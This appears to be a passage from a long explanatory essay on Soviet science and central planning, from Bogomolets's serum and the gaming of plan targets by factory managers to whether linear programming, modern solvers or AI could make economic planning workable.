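History Hit's *Why is Lenin's Embalmed Body on Public Display?* dates the plan to preserve Lenin's body to a secret meeting in October 1923, when party leaders hoped that a preserved Lenin would keep the public loyal. That is hard to reconcile with the months of indecision after his death, but neither version involves revival. The Kennan Institute notes that the officials responsible were called a commission for immortalizing Lenin's memory. The embalmers altered the inside of the body to preserve its appearance, and Yurchak's *Form versus Matter* likewise describes a science devoted to keeping the body fit for public display. The removal of Lenin's brain also suggests that nobody expected to revive him.

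### Bogomolets's serum

Bogomolets, who succeeded Bogdanov at the transfusion institute, thought he could slow aging by stimulating the tissues that form blood and fight disease. McGill University dates his method to 1934. He took spleen and bone marrow from healthy young people who had died in accidents and injected the cells into a horse, which produced antibodies against them. He then made a serum from the horse's blood. A large dose would harm the same tissues in a patient, but he believed that a tiny dose would stimulate them.

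According to McGill University, Stalin wanted to live longer and made Bogomolets director of an institute of clinical physiology. *Bogomolets' serum*, a flippant dictionary entry on Whonamedit, says that Bogomolets promised a life of 140 years and that Stalin supported him lavishly.

During the Second World War, Time's *Medicine* column reported that a dose of Bogomolets's serum was a few hundredths of a cubic centimeter and that two doses might last a lifetime. Bogomolets believed that every dose probably lengthened life, whatever it was prescribed for. Soviet doctors credited the serum with relieving typhus, rheumatism and schizophrenia, speeding the healing of wounds and keeping cancer from returning after surgery. According to Time, Bogomolets told an army newspaper that all hospitals were using it successfully on war injuries.

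Claims for Bogomolets's serum were difficult to disprove because it was supposed only to assist other treatments, so doctors could credit it when a patient recovered and blame the disease or the main treatment when a patient died. American researchers were interested at first, but several studies in the 1940s found no convincing benefit. Bogomolets's death in 1946, at 65, was embarrassing for supporters of his theory but proved little, since nobody can know when he would have died without the serum.

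Soviet doctors continued to study antireticular cytotoxic serum. *Antireticular cytotoxic serum as an agent for stimulating the immunity system* (1978) describes a trial on patients with hardened arteries. The researchers measured changes in the patients' immune systems and concluded that the serum could be used as a stimulant. Even if they were right, stimulating the immune system does not necessarily prolong life.

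### Why the answer took so long

The most direct test of an anti-aging treatment is whether people who receive it live longer, which usually takes decades to determine. A 60-year-old who received Bogomolets's serum in 1936 could not have reached 140 before 2016, by which time every patron and researcher involved would have been dead.

A trial can end before everyone in it has died, but a modest benefit still takes years to detect. A hypothetical trial might give a serum to 1,000 people aged 60 and leave another 1,000 untreated. If 2 percent of the untreated group died each year and the serum cut that rate by a fifth, after one year there would be about 20 deaths without the serum and 16 with it. Even with a useless serum, a gap of at least four deaths in either direction would appear by chance more than half the time. After ten years there would be about 183 deaths without the serum and 149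 with it, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty.

Someone has to decide whether to continue the research before its effect on lifespan is known, and the person who controls the money may be aging and hopeful. Researchers can offer him signs that appear sooner, such as better eyesight or faster recovery from wounds, though these may have no connection with lifespan. Neither Bogdanov nor Bogomolets had to show that anyone had lived longer. Stalin gave Bogdanov an institute after a few years of private experiments, and doctors were giving Bogomolets's serum to wounded soldiers within a decade of its invention.

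The delay does not fully excuse either man, because both could have started with rats, which live for only a few years. Later researchers tested a version of Bogdanov's idea by surgically joining young and old animals so that they shared a bloodstream. *Interventions to restore appropriate immune function in the elderly*, a 2018 review, reports improvements in aging hearts and in mental function, but no reversal of shrinkage in the thymus, where some immune cells mature. Bogdanov's guess was therefore not absurd. The boldest promises were the easiest to check, because a serum that let most people reach 140 would have sharply reduced deaths among the old within a few years.

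### Why so few people were hurt

Bogdanov's experiments did little harm partly because they were small. Each exchange needed two people and an operation, and his first subjects were mostly friends, relatives and students. He also kept the riskiest experiments for himself, which gave him a strong reason to stop if he noticed danger, but he noticed none until it was too late. Koldomasov shared the risk and could easily have died.

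His subjects appear to have been volunteers, although their consent was not always fully free or informed. Koldomasov was a sick student whom other doctors had turned away, and the director of a state institute was offering him a possible cure. Neither of them could have known about the Rh factor. Still, people could refuse, and no official had a quota of exchanges to meet. If the state had made exchanges compulsory, as a believer in physiological collectivism might have wished, they could have spread infections through the whole population.

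Bogomolets's serum reached many more people, including wounded soldiers who could not easily refuse it. The small dose was probably their main protection. A few hundredths of a cubic centimeter, given alongside other treatment, was unlikely to do much harm even if it did no good. A failed transfusion injured only the two people connected to the apparatus, whereas the errors of an agronomist such as Trofim Lysenko could affect the food of people who had never agreed to any experiment.

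## How Soviet planners turned goals into production orders

No Soviet factory could refuse its part in the economic plan. Harrison and Markevich's *Hierarchies and Markets* quotes a well-known legal text of 1935 that called the plan "the law of the Soviet state" and threatened disobedient managers with prosecution. Yet for much of the year managers often had only a draft of the plan, so they could not be sure what it required of them.

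### One planning cycle

Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, used government and ministry files from the 1930s to reconstruct the yearly planning routine. It began in June or July, when the leaders chose a few draft targets, called control figures, for the following year. They also chose a few targets before each quarter. In September 1936, for example, the Politburo decided that industrial output should rise by 17.3 percent in the last quarter and that the railways should load 91,000 cars a day. It also decided how much grain, sugar and vodka should go on sale. This was the most detailed such instruction Markevich and Gregory found, but it did not mention coal or steel.

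The leaders had too few staff to do much more. Gregory's *The Dictator's Orders* puts the staff of the party's Central Committee at 375 in January 1930. Gosplan had about 900 employees, even counting the statisticians, while each major industrial ministry had more than 10,000.

By September or October, Gosplan's specialists had turned the leaders' few figures into a longer list of targets for each ministry. Their main tool was the material balance. A balance for coal compared the expected supply with the needs of steelworks, railways, power stations and households. If needs exceeded supply, the planner had to raise output or cut a user's share, and either change could upset the balance for another good. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005), a survey of research in the Stalin-era archives, reports that in the early 1930s Gosplan's fullest set of balances covered only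 30 raw materials, eight sources of energy and four types of machinery.

Each ministry divided its targets among its branch administrations, which divided them among factories, and everyone bargained over the numbers. In October 1935 the ministry of heavy industry offered to raise output by 19.7 percent, and Gosplan demanded at least 28. The ministry agreed to 26 but asked for another 1.5 billion rubles of investment, and the Politburo gave it half. Officials seldom lowered a target outright. When the Gorky region asked to lower its timber target from 25 million cubic meters to 23 million, a special commission that included the head of Gosplan and the timber minister refused, but sent the region 50 extra tractors.

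The government approved the national plan around New Year, and factories settled their main targets with their branch administrations between January and March. Formal approval could take much longer. In 1937, most metal plants received approval for that year's plan only in August or September. Until then, they worked from quarterly targets and preliminary agreements, which any superior could change.

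Toward the end of the year, factories had to submit a complete plan, including costs and finances. Many had never received targets for these, so they made them up afterwards to have something to report against. Their superiors then used these plans as benchmarks for later ones.

### A plan for coal and steel

In 1974 Gosplan published a manual that described planning as balancing a large number of equations. A made-up economy with two goods shows the difficulty. Suppose the leaders want 100 tons of coal and 100 tons of steel for final uses, such as heating homes and building tanks. Making a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal, and making a ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel.

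A planner who orders 100 tons each of steel and coal has forgotten that the two industries use each other's products. The steelworks need 50 tons of coal and the mines need 10 tons of steel, so he corrects the order by hand to 150 tons of coal and 110 tons of steel. He is still short of both, because the extra 10 tons of steel require 5 more tons of coal and the extra 50 tons of coal require 5 more tons of steel.

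| Corrections made | Planned coal | Planned steel | Coal shortage | Steel shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| One | 150 | 110 | 5 | 5 |
| Two | 155 | 115 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Three | 157.5 | 115.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A consistent plan has to satisfy two equations at once:

coal = 100 + 0.5 × steel

steel = 100 + 0.1 × coal

Substituting the second equation into the first gives coal = 150 + 0.05 × coal, so the totals are about 157.9 tons of coal and 115.8 tons of steel.

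If the planner stops after one correction, the economy will run short even if every miner and steelworker does exactly what the plan requires. Producing 150 tons of coal and 110 tons of steel leaves 95 tons of each for final use, 5 tons below the target. The shortage can be worse when some customers come first. If officials insist on delivering all 100 tons of coal to final users, the steelworks get only 50 tons and can make only 100 tons of steel. The mines need 15 of those, which leaves 85 tons for final use, 15 tons below the target.

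Two more corrections would nearly fix this plan, but in a real economy each correction affects many other goods, and the officials had only a few months. Linear programming, a later mathematical method, could have helped with the arithmetic, but not with finding out whether steelworks really needed half a ton of coal per ton of steel. The planner had to get that number from people in the steel industry, who had good reason to say 0.6. If he believed them, his plan would still be consistent, but it would call for about 170 tons of coal, and the steelworks would end the year with nearly 12 tons of coal to spare.

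### How managers protected themselves

According to *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a factory director who missed his monthly output target by one percentage point lost a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 percent of his salary. He could do his job well and still miss the target, because suppliers delivered late and superiors raised targets without warning. The safest course was to ask for more materials than he needed and understate his factory's capacity.

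Soviet officials knew that factories requested more supplies than they needed. A minister of heavy industry once asked how his factories had fully met their production plans with half of the supplies they had requested. A subordinate replied that he had wondered too and had suspected they were using leftover stocks, but the previous year's report showed output at 103 percent of the plan with 40 percent of the requested supplies.

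Supply officials therefore cut requests by guesswork. One said that his department gave 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then reversed the amounts in the next quarter to see what happened. A manager who asked for only what he needed risked getting half of it, so even honest managers had reason to exaggerate.

In 1958 investigators found that a cotton farm in Uzbekistan had been growing part of its crop on undeclared land, which made its yields look better. A textile factory near Vladimir had met its target with machines that were not in its plan. Such hidden capacity protected managers against late deliveries or sudden orders, but it also gave planners a false picture of what the economy could produce.

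Managers concentrated on the target that their superiors checked, which was usually the value of output in rubles. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan. The government tried to change this in 1937 by telling officials to judge factories by finished products of the right type and quality. Markevich and Gregory doubt that such orders could work, because many factories had only output targets until the work was over.

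Exceeding a target could also hurt a director, because planners commonly set the next one by adding something to last year's result. Russians called this planning "from the achieved level". A director whose factory can make 120 tractors a year might have a target of 100. If he makes 120 and the planners add 5, his next target is 125, and he will miss it. If he makes 102, the next target is 107, and he can collect bonuses for several more years. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Because the director holds back, the planners never find out that the factory could make 120 tractors.

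Basing each year's allocations on the previous year's had one advantage: it reduced quarrels over scarce goods. When Soviet factories began to produce motor vehicles in quantity, customers received only 15 percent of what they ordered. By early 1937 they received almost 90 percent, partly because production had grown and partly because customers had learned that their share would resemble last year's and had stopped asking for much more. Gregory and Harrison note that the first distribution had been essentially random, so the practice also kept that random distribution in place.

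### False accounts

Managers who ran out of reserves sometimes lied about meeting their plans. On August 31, 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had completed its August plan, but it did not finish the work until September 15. At the end of September it was still 44 percent short of that month's plan. The provincial party secretary knew, and told the director to make up the difference in five days. On October 2 the factory reported fulfilling 100.3 percent of its September plan, and on October 6 the minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers, who were still finishing September's tanks, began to grumble about the prize, which is probably how the scheme came to light.

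Chelyabinsk's builders did something similar with housing. In the last days of 1960, local leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although the buildings lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. City officials had shared a bonus of a million rubles for the previous year's plan, which they had also failed to complete properly. Angry residents made the matter public, which the users of a badly made machine part were less likely to do.

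In the largest known case, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, launched a campaign in December 1958 to match American meat consumption by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party secretary in Ryazan, promised enormous increases. After Khrushchev praised him in public, other regions made promises of their own. Ryazan slaughtered its herds, including horses, and officials counted the same meat several times as it passed from one province to another. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself. Nine months later the party adopted its program for reaching communism by 1980.

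Harrison used two sets of records to measure the size of such frauds. In 59 trials from 1946 and 1947, the average fraud covered a shortfall of about a quarter of the plan. In 88 cases that party investigators confirmed between 1943 and 1962, the average was 22 percent. Both averages are probably too high for Soviet industry as a whole. Officials tended to select serious cases, and former employees who emigrated said that small lies were common and large ones rare. Higher officials were best placed to correct false reports, but they often knew about the fraud and seldom went to court over it, because they needed good results from the factories below them.

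### The soft budget constraint

A firm has a soft budget constraint when it can expect the state to cover its losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to explain why socialist economies were always short of goods. A private firm that buys too much steel eventually runs out of money, but a Soviet factory could usually get a subsidy or more credit, so the price of steel did little to limit how much it ordered. When thousands of factories behave this way, demand can outrun any increase in production, so even a perfectly consistent plan would not have ended the shortages.

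Factories took goods meant for shops and used them in production. The economist Byung-Yeon Kim found evidence of this in Gosplan's files from after Stalin's death. The diversion left households without enough to buy, so they saved more than they wanted to.

Kornai thought that governments rescued firms out of a kind of paternalism. Gregory and Harrison trace the Soviet practice to the 1920s, when the leadership gave up financial discipline to move money into heavy industry and the army. After that, it could not credibly threaten to let a factory fail. Military officials kept paying for unsuccessful research, including work on steam-powered bombers, partly because they had already spent so much on it.

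However, managers had to lobby for the money, and many found it easier to overcharge their customers. When one buyer objected to an illegal price, the supplier warned him that it would remember the objection when he placed his next order. The metals administration had only three people to set official prices for all its products, so it could hardly check what suppliers charged.

### What Stalin could control

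After the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, historians could compare the published plans with Stalin's letters and the Politburo's decisions. Gregory and Harrison conclude that Stalin wanted the largest possible surplus of output over consumption and intended to invest most of it. Between 1928 and 1937, national output doubled while investment quadrupled.

Stalin paid close attention to what workers ate. He personally ordered consumer goods for cities where productivity was falling, and the Politburo cut investment in 1933 and 1937 when it seemed to be straining the economy. Stalin never set out his reasoning as a theory, but Gregory and Harrison infer from his decisions that he thought hungry workers would produce less and might strike. His concern did not extend to the peasants, whose grain he continued to take during the famine.

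He also tried to get more work out of people by force. From June 1940 it was a crime for a worker to miss twenty minutes of work without permission. But managers were short of labor and often covered for their employees. In 1947, eight industrial ministries recorded almost a third of a million workers who had illegally left their jobs, and the courts convicted fewer than 55,000 of them.

Stalin's power created a problem that Gregory calls the "dictator's curse". Since Stalin could reverse any decision and punish whoever had made it, his subordinates preferred to let him decide. One Politburo meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda. The Politburo made thousands of decisions a year, down to the price of vegetables and metro tickets in Moscow. Stalin spent 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934. In September 1933 he complained that the papers were "piling up to my chest" and told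 his colleagues to decide for themselves. A few weeks later he scolded them for departing from his list of who should get tractors.

The leaders constantly overrode their own rules. Researchers who searched the ministries' files for a finalized annual plan found only one, for light industry in 1939. Early in 1933 the Politburo tripled Kazakhstan's allocation of vehicles and gave 90 percent of the country's cars to officials who supervised farming, although its own committee had already approved a different distribution. Stalin defended such changes by saying that only bureaucrats thought planning ended when the plan was written. Any plan does need revision, but ministries and branch administrations also changed orders as they liked, without working out the effects on other factories. In July 1937 the director of a metal plant begged his superiors to stop altering his orders for rolled steel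 in ways unrelated to the metals balance.

Stalin saw that he needed honest information, so he did not hold Gosplan responsible for the economy's results, in order to give it no reason to lie about them. Yet Gosplan got most of its numbers from the producers, and its staff had learned to be careful about what they said. In 1929, when Stalin was purging officials who argued for realistic plans, specialists joked that they would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones.

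The leadership could still correct a mistake when someone powerful reported it. In 1931 Ordzhonikidze, the minister for industry, had engineering reports showing that the targets for pig iron were impossible. That November the Politburo cut the 1932 target from 17 million tons to between 9 and 10 million. Gosplan had also proposed lower targets, which Gregory thinks it would not have dared to do without Stalin's approval.

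Ordzhonikidze had less success in changing the system itself. At the end of 1932 he put part of his proposal for a wholesale market into practice. He canceled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries, and told the factories to make their own arrangements. Suppliers did not know whom to serve first, and refusing an order was a crime. Buyers, with little reason to worry about cost, asked for far more than they needed. "This sudden freedom caused panic," the historian R. W. Davies wrote. The Politburo soon ended the experiment.

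Gregory and Harrison conclude that partial reforms like this one, if anything, made matters worse. Factory managers wanted freedom from foolish orders, but without real competition or the risk of bankruptcy, they used that freedom to grab resources. Their superiors then stepped in again, as the managers had expected, so the managers had no reason to stop hoarding. Davies suspected that a market of this kind could not have worked with the amount of investment the leaders demanded in 1932, in which case Ordzhonikidze could not have fixed the method without questioning that demand.

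### How much of the growth was Stalin's doing

The system was wasteful, but it built a great deal of industry. *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) estimates that output per head rose by 80 percent between 1928 and 1940. Production of pig iron rose by a factor of 4.5, electricity by 9 and machine tools by 20. The growth was very uneven. According to Harrison, four fifths of the rise in national income between 1917 and 1940 came in the four years from 1934 to 1937.

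The results were most impressive in weapons, where the leaders concentrated their attention and could copy what foreign armies were building. In the late 1920s the Soviet Union was only about a quarter as rich per person as Britain, but its aircraft industry made more than 4,000 planes a year in the 1930s and nearly 30,000 a year during the Second World War.

To judge how much credit Stalin deserves for this growth, we have to estimate what would have happened without him. The economic historian Robert Allen compared two alternatives in *Farm to Factory* (2003) and reached a fairly favorable verdict. In the first, Russia has no communist revolution. Allen thought that its growth before 1913 had depended on temporary advantages, such as high grain prices, and that it would probably have developed as slowly as many other poor countries. In the second, the communists keep the private farming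 that Lenin had allowed in 1921 but still invest heavily in industry. In Allen's simulation, this economy grows almost as fast as the real one. He therefore credited state investment with most of the growth and collectivization with little. He also thought soft budgets helped, because they led factories to hire people whom a profit-seeking firm would have left unemployed.

In a 2013 paper with the same title as their earlier presentation, Cheremukhin and colleagues instead asked what would have happened if the tsarist economy had continued. They used a standard model of economic growth to estimate how badly the economy of 1885 to 1913 had misused its labor and capital, then assumed those inefficiencies would have persisted. By this measure, Stalin's policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940, but better off by 16 percent after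 1941. Someone born in 1928 was 1 percent worse off over a lifetime, not counting the harm done by repression.

In Antidismal's *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's* (2014), the economists answer the question in their title with "a definite 'no'". That fairly answers the claim that Russia could not have industrialized without Stalin. But a loss of 1 percent is close to zero, and the later gain depends on how fast a tsarist economy would have grown after 1940, which nobody can observe.

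The disagreement with Allen is largely about how promising tsarist Russia was. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia*, the published version of the 2013 paper, attributes tsarist Russia's failure to industrialize mainly to monopolies and barriers to starting new businesses. A later government might have removed these without collectivization, in which case the tsarist trend is too low a standard and Stalin's record looks worse. If Allen is right that the old sources of growth were running out, the trend is too high a standard. *How Could Russia Have Developed without the Revolution of 1917?* uses a third method, which builds a hypothetical Russia from other countries' records. In most versions this Russia is poorer in the 1930s than the Soviet Union was, which supports Allen, but the result changes with the details of the method.

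None of these estimates includes a value for the millions of deaths from famine. Allen thought well of Soviet growth, but his second comparison is the most damning on this point because it suggests that the country could have built most of its new factories without forcing the peasants into collective farms.

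## Whether better computation could have saved central planning

In 1938 engineers from a Soviet plywood trust asked Leonid Kantorovich, a young mathematician in Leningrad, how to divide several kinds of wood among cutting machines that worked at different speeds. He published a general method the next year, and in 1942 he wrote a longer version that applied it to the whole economy. Gosplan rejected it. The method, now called linear programming, finds the best of all the consistent plans once someone has defined "best", whereas a material balance shows only whether a plan is consistent.

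### Values come before prices

Suppose an economy makes two goods, in quantities x and y, from 100 units of labor and 80 units of steel. Each unit of the first good takes two units of labor and one of steel, and each unit of the second takes one of labor and two of steel. The plan must therefore satisfy two limits:

2x + y ≤ 100 (labor)

x + 2y ≤ 80 (steel)

Planners who value the goods equally want to maximize x + y. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 180, so x + y cannot exceed 60. The plan x = 40, y = 20 reaches that maximum.

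The calculation also gives each input a shadow price, which is the gain from one more unit of it. With 101 units of labor the best total rises to 60⅓, so the shadow price of labor is ⅓. An extra unit of steel is worth the same. A planner can use these prices to judge new techniques. A process that saves one unit of steel but takes two more units of labor is not worth adopting, because the steel is worth ⅓ and the labor ⅔. Kantorovich called shadow prices "objectively determined valuations", hoping that leaving out the word "price" would avoid a quarrel with Marxists who held that only labor creates value.

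Now suppose the planners value the first good three times as highly as the second, so that they maximize 3x + y. The best plan is then to make 50 units of the first good and none of the second, which is worth 150, compared with 140 for the old plan. Labor's shadow price rises to 1½, and steel's falls to zero because 30 units are left over. The best plan changed only because the planners' values did, so they could not choose between the two plans from data about the factories alone, however much they had.

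Kantorovich tried to get around this by fixing the proportions of the goods and maximizing the amount produced in those proportions. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects that somebody still has to choose the proportions (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012). In the example, requiring two units of the first good for every unit of the second again gives 40 and 20. Requiring equal amounts gives 26⅔ of each and leaves 20 units of labor idle.

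With two goods, rough values may be enough, since the first plan stays best as long as neither good is worth more than twice the other. But nobody has a considered opinion about the relative value of millions of goods, and Shalizi thinks a dictator would be no better able to judge it than anyone else. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in the details, and those choices also depend on values. A private firm has an easier task because it can compare its options by profit.

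### OGAS and Cybersyn

After Stalin's death, Kantorovich's supporters tried again. In 1954 one of them told the prime minister that the new methods would raise national output by at least 50 to 70 percent. Gosplan's economists answered that the calculation would need too much information, although they accepted the methods for smaller tasks such as planning transport.

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, a Soviet computer scientist, proposed a nationwide computer network for managing the economy, which became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. According to *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds AI developers, the proposal alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to set up a special task force. Glushkov budgeted more than a trillion of today's dollars for the network and argued that it would pay for itself several times over, but the authorities refused to fund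 it.

Cost may not have been the only obstacle, since ministries and factory directors who hid capacity had little reason to welcome a system that might expose it. The network would not have stopped them from lying, either. The cotton farm that grew part of its crop on undeclared land could have left that land off an electronic form as easily as a paper one. Mathematicians can allow for random errors in the data because these tend to cancel out, but Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for lies.

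Chile's socialist government began a more modest project, Cybersyn, in 1971. Factories sent frequent reports by telex, and statistical software flagged unusual figures that might need attention. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, values the project as a feedback system in which people still made the decisions and only some problems went up to a higher level. It did not attempt to compute the best plan for the country. The military coup of 1973 ended Cybersyn before anyone could learn how well it would have worked over several years.

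### The thousand-year calculation

In Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty*, somebody works out that the best available machine would need a hundred million years to run Glushkov's scheme. That figure is fiction, but Shalizi made a similar estimate with the algorithms of 2012. The best general guarantee he could find for solving a linear program with n variables and m constraints was a number of steps proportional to

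(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m is not much larger than n, the effort grows roughly like n to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long.

The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good commercial program could already handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. But the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is not much use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion variables, and the computation would take about a thousand years instead of one second.

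He also ruled out some of the easier solutions. Accepting a less exact answer saves little time under this guarantee, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the error. Setting the best prices and letting factories trade at them, which the economists in the novel prefer, takes as much computation as the full plan. If planners divided the economy into separate problems and ignored the connections between them, each computer would behave much like a firm, and the plan would suffer from the same lack of coordination that socialists criticized in markets.

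The computer scientist Paul Cockshott had argued that modern computers could handle planning. Shalizi replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that Cockshott had solved an easier problem. Cockshott's method calculates the inputs needed for a given list of outputs, as in the earlier example of coal and steel. It assumes that planners have already decided what to make and chosen one way of making each good. In a test with 2,600 industries, Fernández Salguero completed this calculation in less than a hundredth of a second.

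Since 2012, researchers have also made great progress on the harder problem. *PDLP* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver that starts with a guess at the quantities and shadow prices and improves them in turn. It raises the price of any input that the plan overuses, shifts production toward goods that are worth more than their inputs, and repeats. Each round takes little computation, and the solver needs far less memory than older methods. On a single machine, it solved eight of eleven very large problems within six days, to within 1 percent of the best possible value. The main older method solved three and ran out of memory on the rest.

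*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, 2026) describes a similar method spread over many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips also used to train AI models. The paper's largest problem has more variables than Shalizi's national plan.

| Problem | Variables | Constraints | GPUs | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up supply chain | 13.6 billion | 2 million | 76 | 32 minutes |
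| Bound on the shortest tour of 100 million stars | 1.2 billion | 163 million | 8 | 10 minutes |
| Locating heat sources, easier version | 32 million | 16 million | 8 | 8 hours |
| Locating heat sources, harder version | 32 million | 16 million | – | Not solved |

Shalizi's thousand years is therefore no longer a safe estimate for a problem with 12 billion variables. It came from a guarantee that covers even the hardest linear programs, and many real ones are much easier. However, the supply chain in the table has only 34 kinds of goods, and nearly all of its variables are possible shipments between 20,000 factories per good and 20,000 warehouses. A national plan would need a balance for every good in every place, or about 12 billion constraints, more than 70 times as many as any problem in the table. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the solver finished only one of the two heat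 problems, which have the same dimensions.

It is hard to say which of these problems an economy most resembles. Its structure may help, because most goods require only a few other goods as inputs, but nearly everything requires labor, fuel and transport. Shalizi described the difficulties as "about scale, not principle" and expected the limits of planning to recede as computers improved. They have receded faster than he expected in the earlier essay, where he joked that a novelist might set the optimal planned economy in the early 22nd century.

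Another of his objections has held up better. Linear programming assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, but a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with ten passengers as with a hundred. Once a plan includes fixed costs like these, no general method reliably finds the best answer quickly. Markets also handle such industries badly, often producing monopolies, so this objection is a stronger argument against the promise of a perfect plan than for markets.

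### The knowledge that planners lack

The oldest objection to socialist planning was about prices rather than computing speed. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that if the state owned all the machines and materials, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices. Without those prices, planners could not tell which way of making something was cheapest. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Kantorovich's shadow prices are another answer to Mises, since they put a value on steel without anyone trading it.

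Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" (quoted by Cosmos Institute) and thought a computer could replace it. The modern solver adjusts prices much as his planning board would have, which shows that he was right about the arithmetic. But Lange's board would have had to find out every production method and every stock of materials, which the solver already has in memory.

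Friedrich Hayek, who had studied with Mises, argued in 1945 that the facts an economy runs on are never available to a single mind. Many of them concern what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the fact that a truck is about to make a journey half empty. The driver could report this to a ministry, but he would probably have left by the time an official found him a load.

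People also know things they cannot put into a report. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and an experienced bank manager may sense that a borrower is in trouble before she can point to any evidence. A central plan would therefore have gaps even if every manager reported honestly.

Hayek later argued that competition creates some of the knowledge it uses. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Many consumers came to want one only once they could buy it, so no computer could have collected that preference in 1978, however good its connection to the public.

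Even Trotsky accepted part of this argument. In a passage Shalizi quotes, Trotsky wrote that "the plan is checked and, to a considerable degree, realized through the market". Shalizi agrees that producers need to learn what people actually take home, although he adds that markets respond only to people with money. He would accept some other source of feedback, but he knew of none that worked as well for an entire economy.

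### Whether AI changes the argument

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can turn local and tacit knowledge into data that a company can copy and send to headquarters, and it lets headquarters process far more of that data at once. As evidence that machines can learn tacit skills, they cite self-driving cars and systems that learn the habits of expert workers from records of their work.

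They develop the argument with a model of a firm that has a headquarters and two local managers, as in a small chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighborhood likes, because she will still profit from the knowledge if she falls out with the chain. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them better. When a manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, local ownership always comes out ahead in the model. Once AI can transfer the knowledge, central ownership is better whenever

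λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of her uncoordinated return that she could earn without headquarters. If she could earn a fifth of that return without headquarters, the condition is met when coordination raises the return by more than 60 percent. Central ownership can also win when the gain is smaller, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

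A larger version of the model has N managers and a headquarters that can keep track of only K of them. The condition then becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α of one fifth, a headquarters that can follow only ten of them needs a λ of about 12. If AI lets it follow all 100, the λ it needs falls to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to American retailing as early evidence. In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to its head office in Arkansas, where managers came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of the retail sector has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. These figures fit the theory, but most of the change happened before modern AI, and large chains also gained from cheaper imports and greater bargaining power over suppliers.

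A more basic difficulty is that a firm relies on markets that a central planner would not have. Walmart buys and sells at market prices, its customers can go elsewhere, and it can judge a decision by whether it makes money. It does not have to decide how much a winter coat should be worth compared with a tractor. The model explains why AI might produce larger, more centralized companies, and the paper raises the concern that this would also concentrate political power. But the model does not show how a national planner without markets would choose the relative values needed before any calculation could begin.

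In a direct reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Cosmos Institute argues that training data can never capture a bank manager's judgment, because somebody has to decide what to record, and that decision already depends on tacit knowledge. It adds that AI does badly at complicated social reasoning. These arguments are the weaker part of the reply. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory could replace a driver's skill, but cars now drive themselves, as the institute concedes. A system that learns from raw video and its own mistakes depends less and less on what people chose to write down.

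The argument about knowledge that does not exist yet is harder to answer with better data. An AI planner could run experiments and launch its own Walkman, but it might not let other people try ideas it had rejected. Morita launched the Walkman over the objections of the rest of his company, and Sony would have borne the loss if he had been wrong. Under a single plan, an inventor whose idea is rejected has nobody else to ask. Several independent AI planners could give inventors that choice, but they would begin to resemble competing firms.

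*How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) supports this view with history. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit but fell behind in computing, where its centrally run electronics city, Zelenograd, could not keep up with Silicon Valley's many competing firms. The coordinated economies of Japan and Western Europe also did well while they were improving known technologies, and less well when the frontier moved to software. These countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of central control. It does suggest that central planning may look most successful while a country is catching up, when others have already discovered what works.

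### A simulated contest

Fernández Salguero tried to compare planning and markets by computer simulation. The program creates artificial economies with 150 industries and 140 firms. A planner receives slightly inaccurate figures for demand, works out what each industry must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In a second version, firms adjust their output and prices over ten rounds. A third version, the "meta-market", adds smoother prices and larger reserves. The program then scores each system on eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, corruption and pollution, so lower scores are better.

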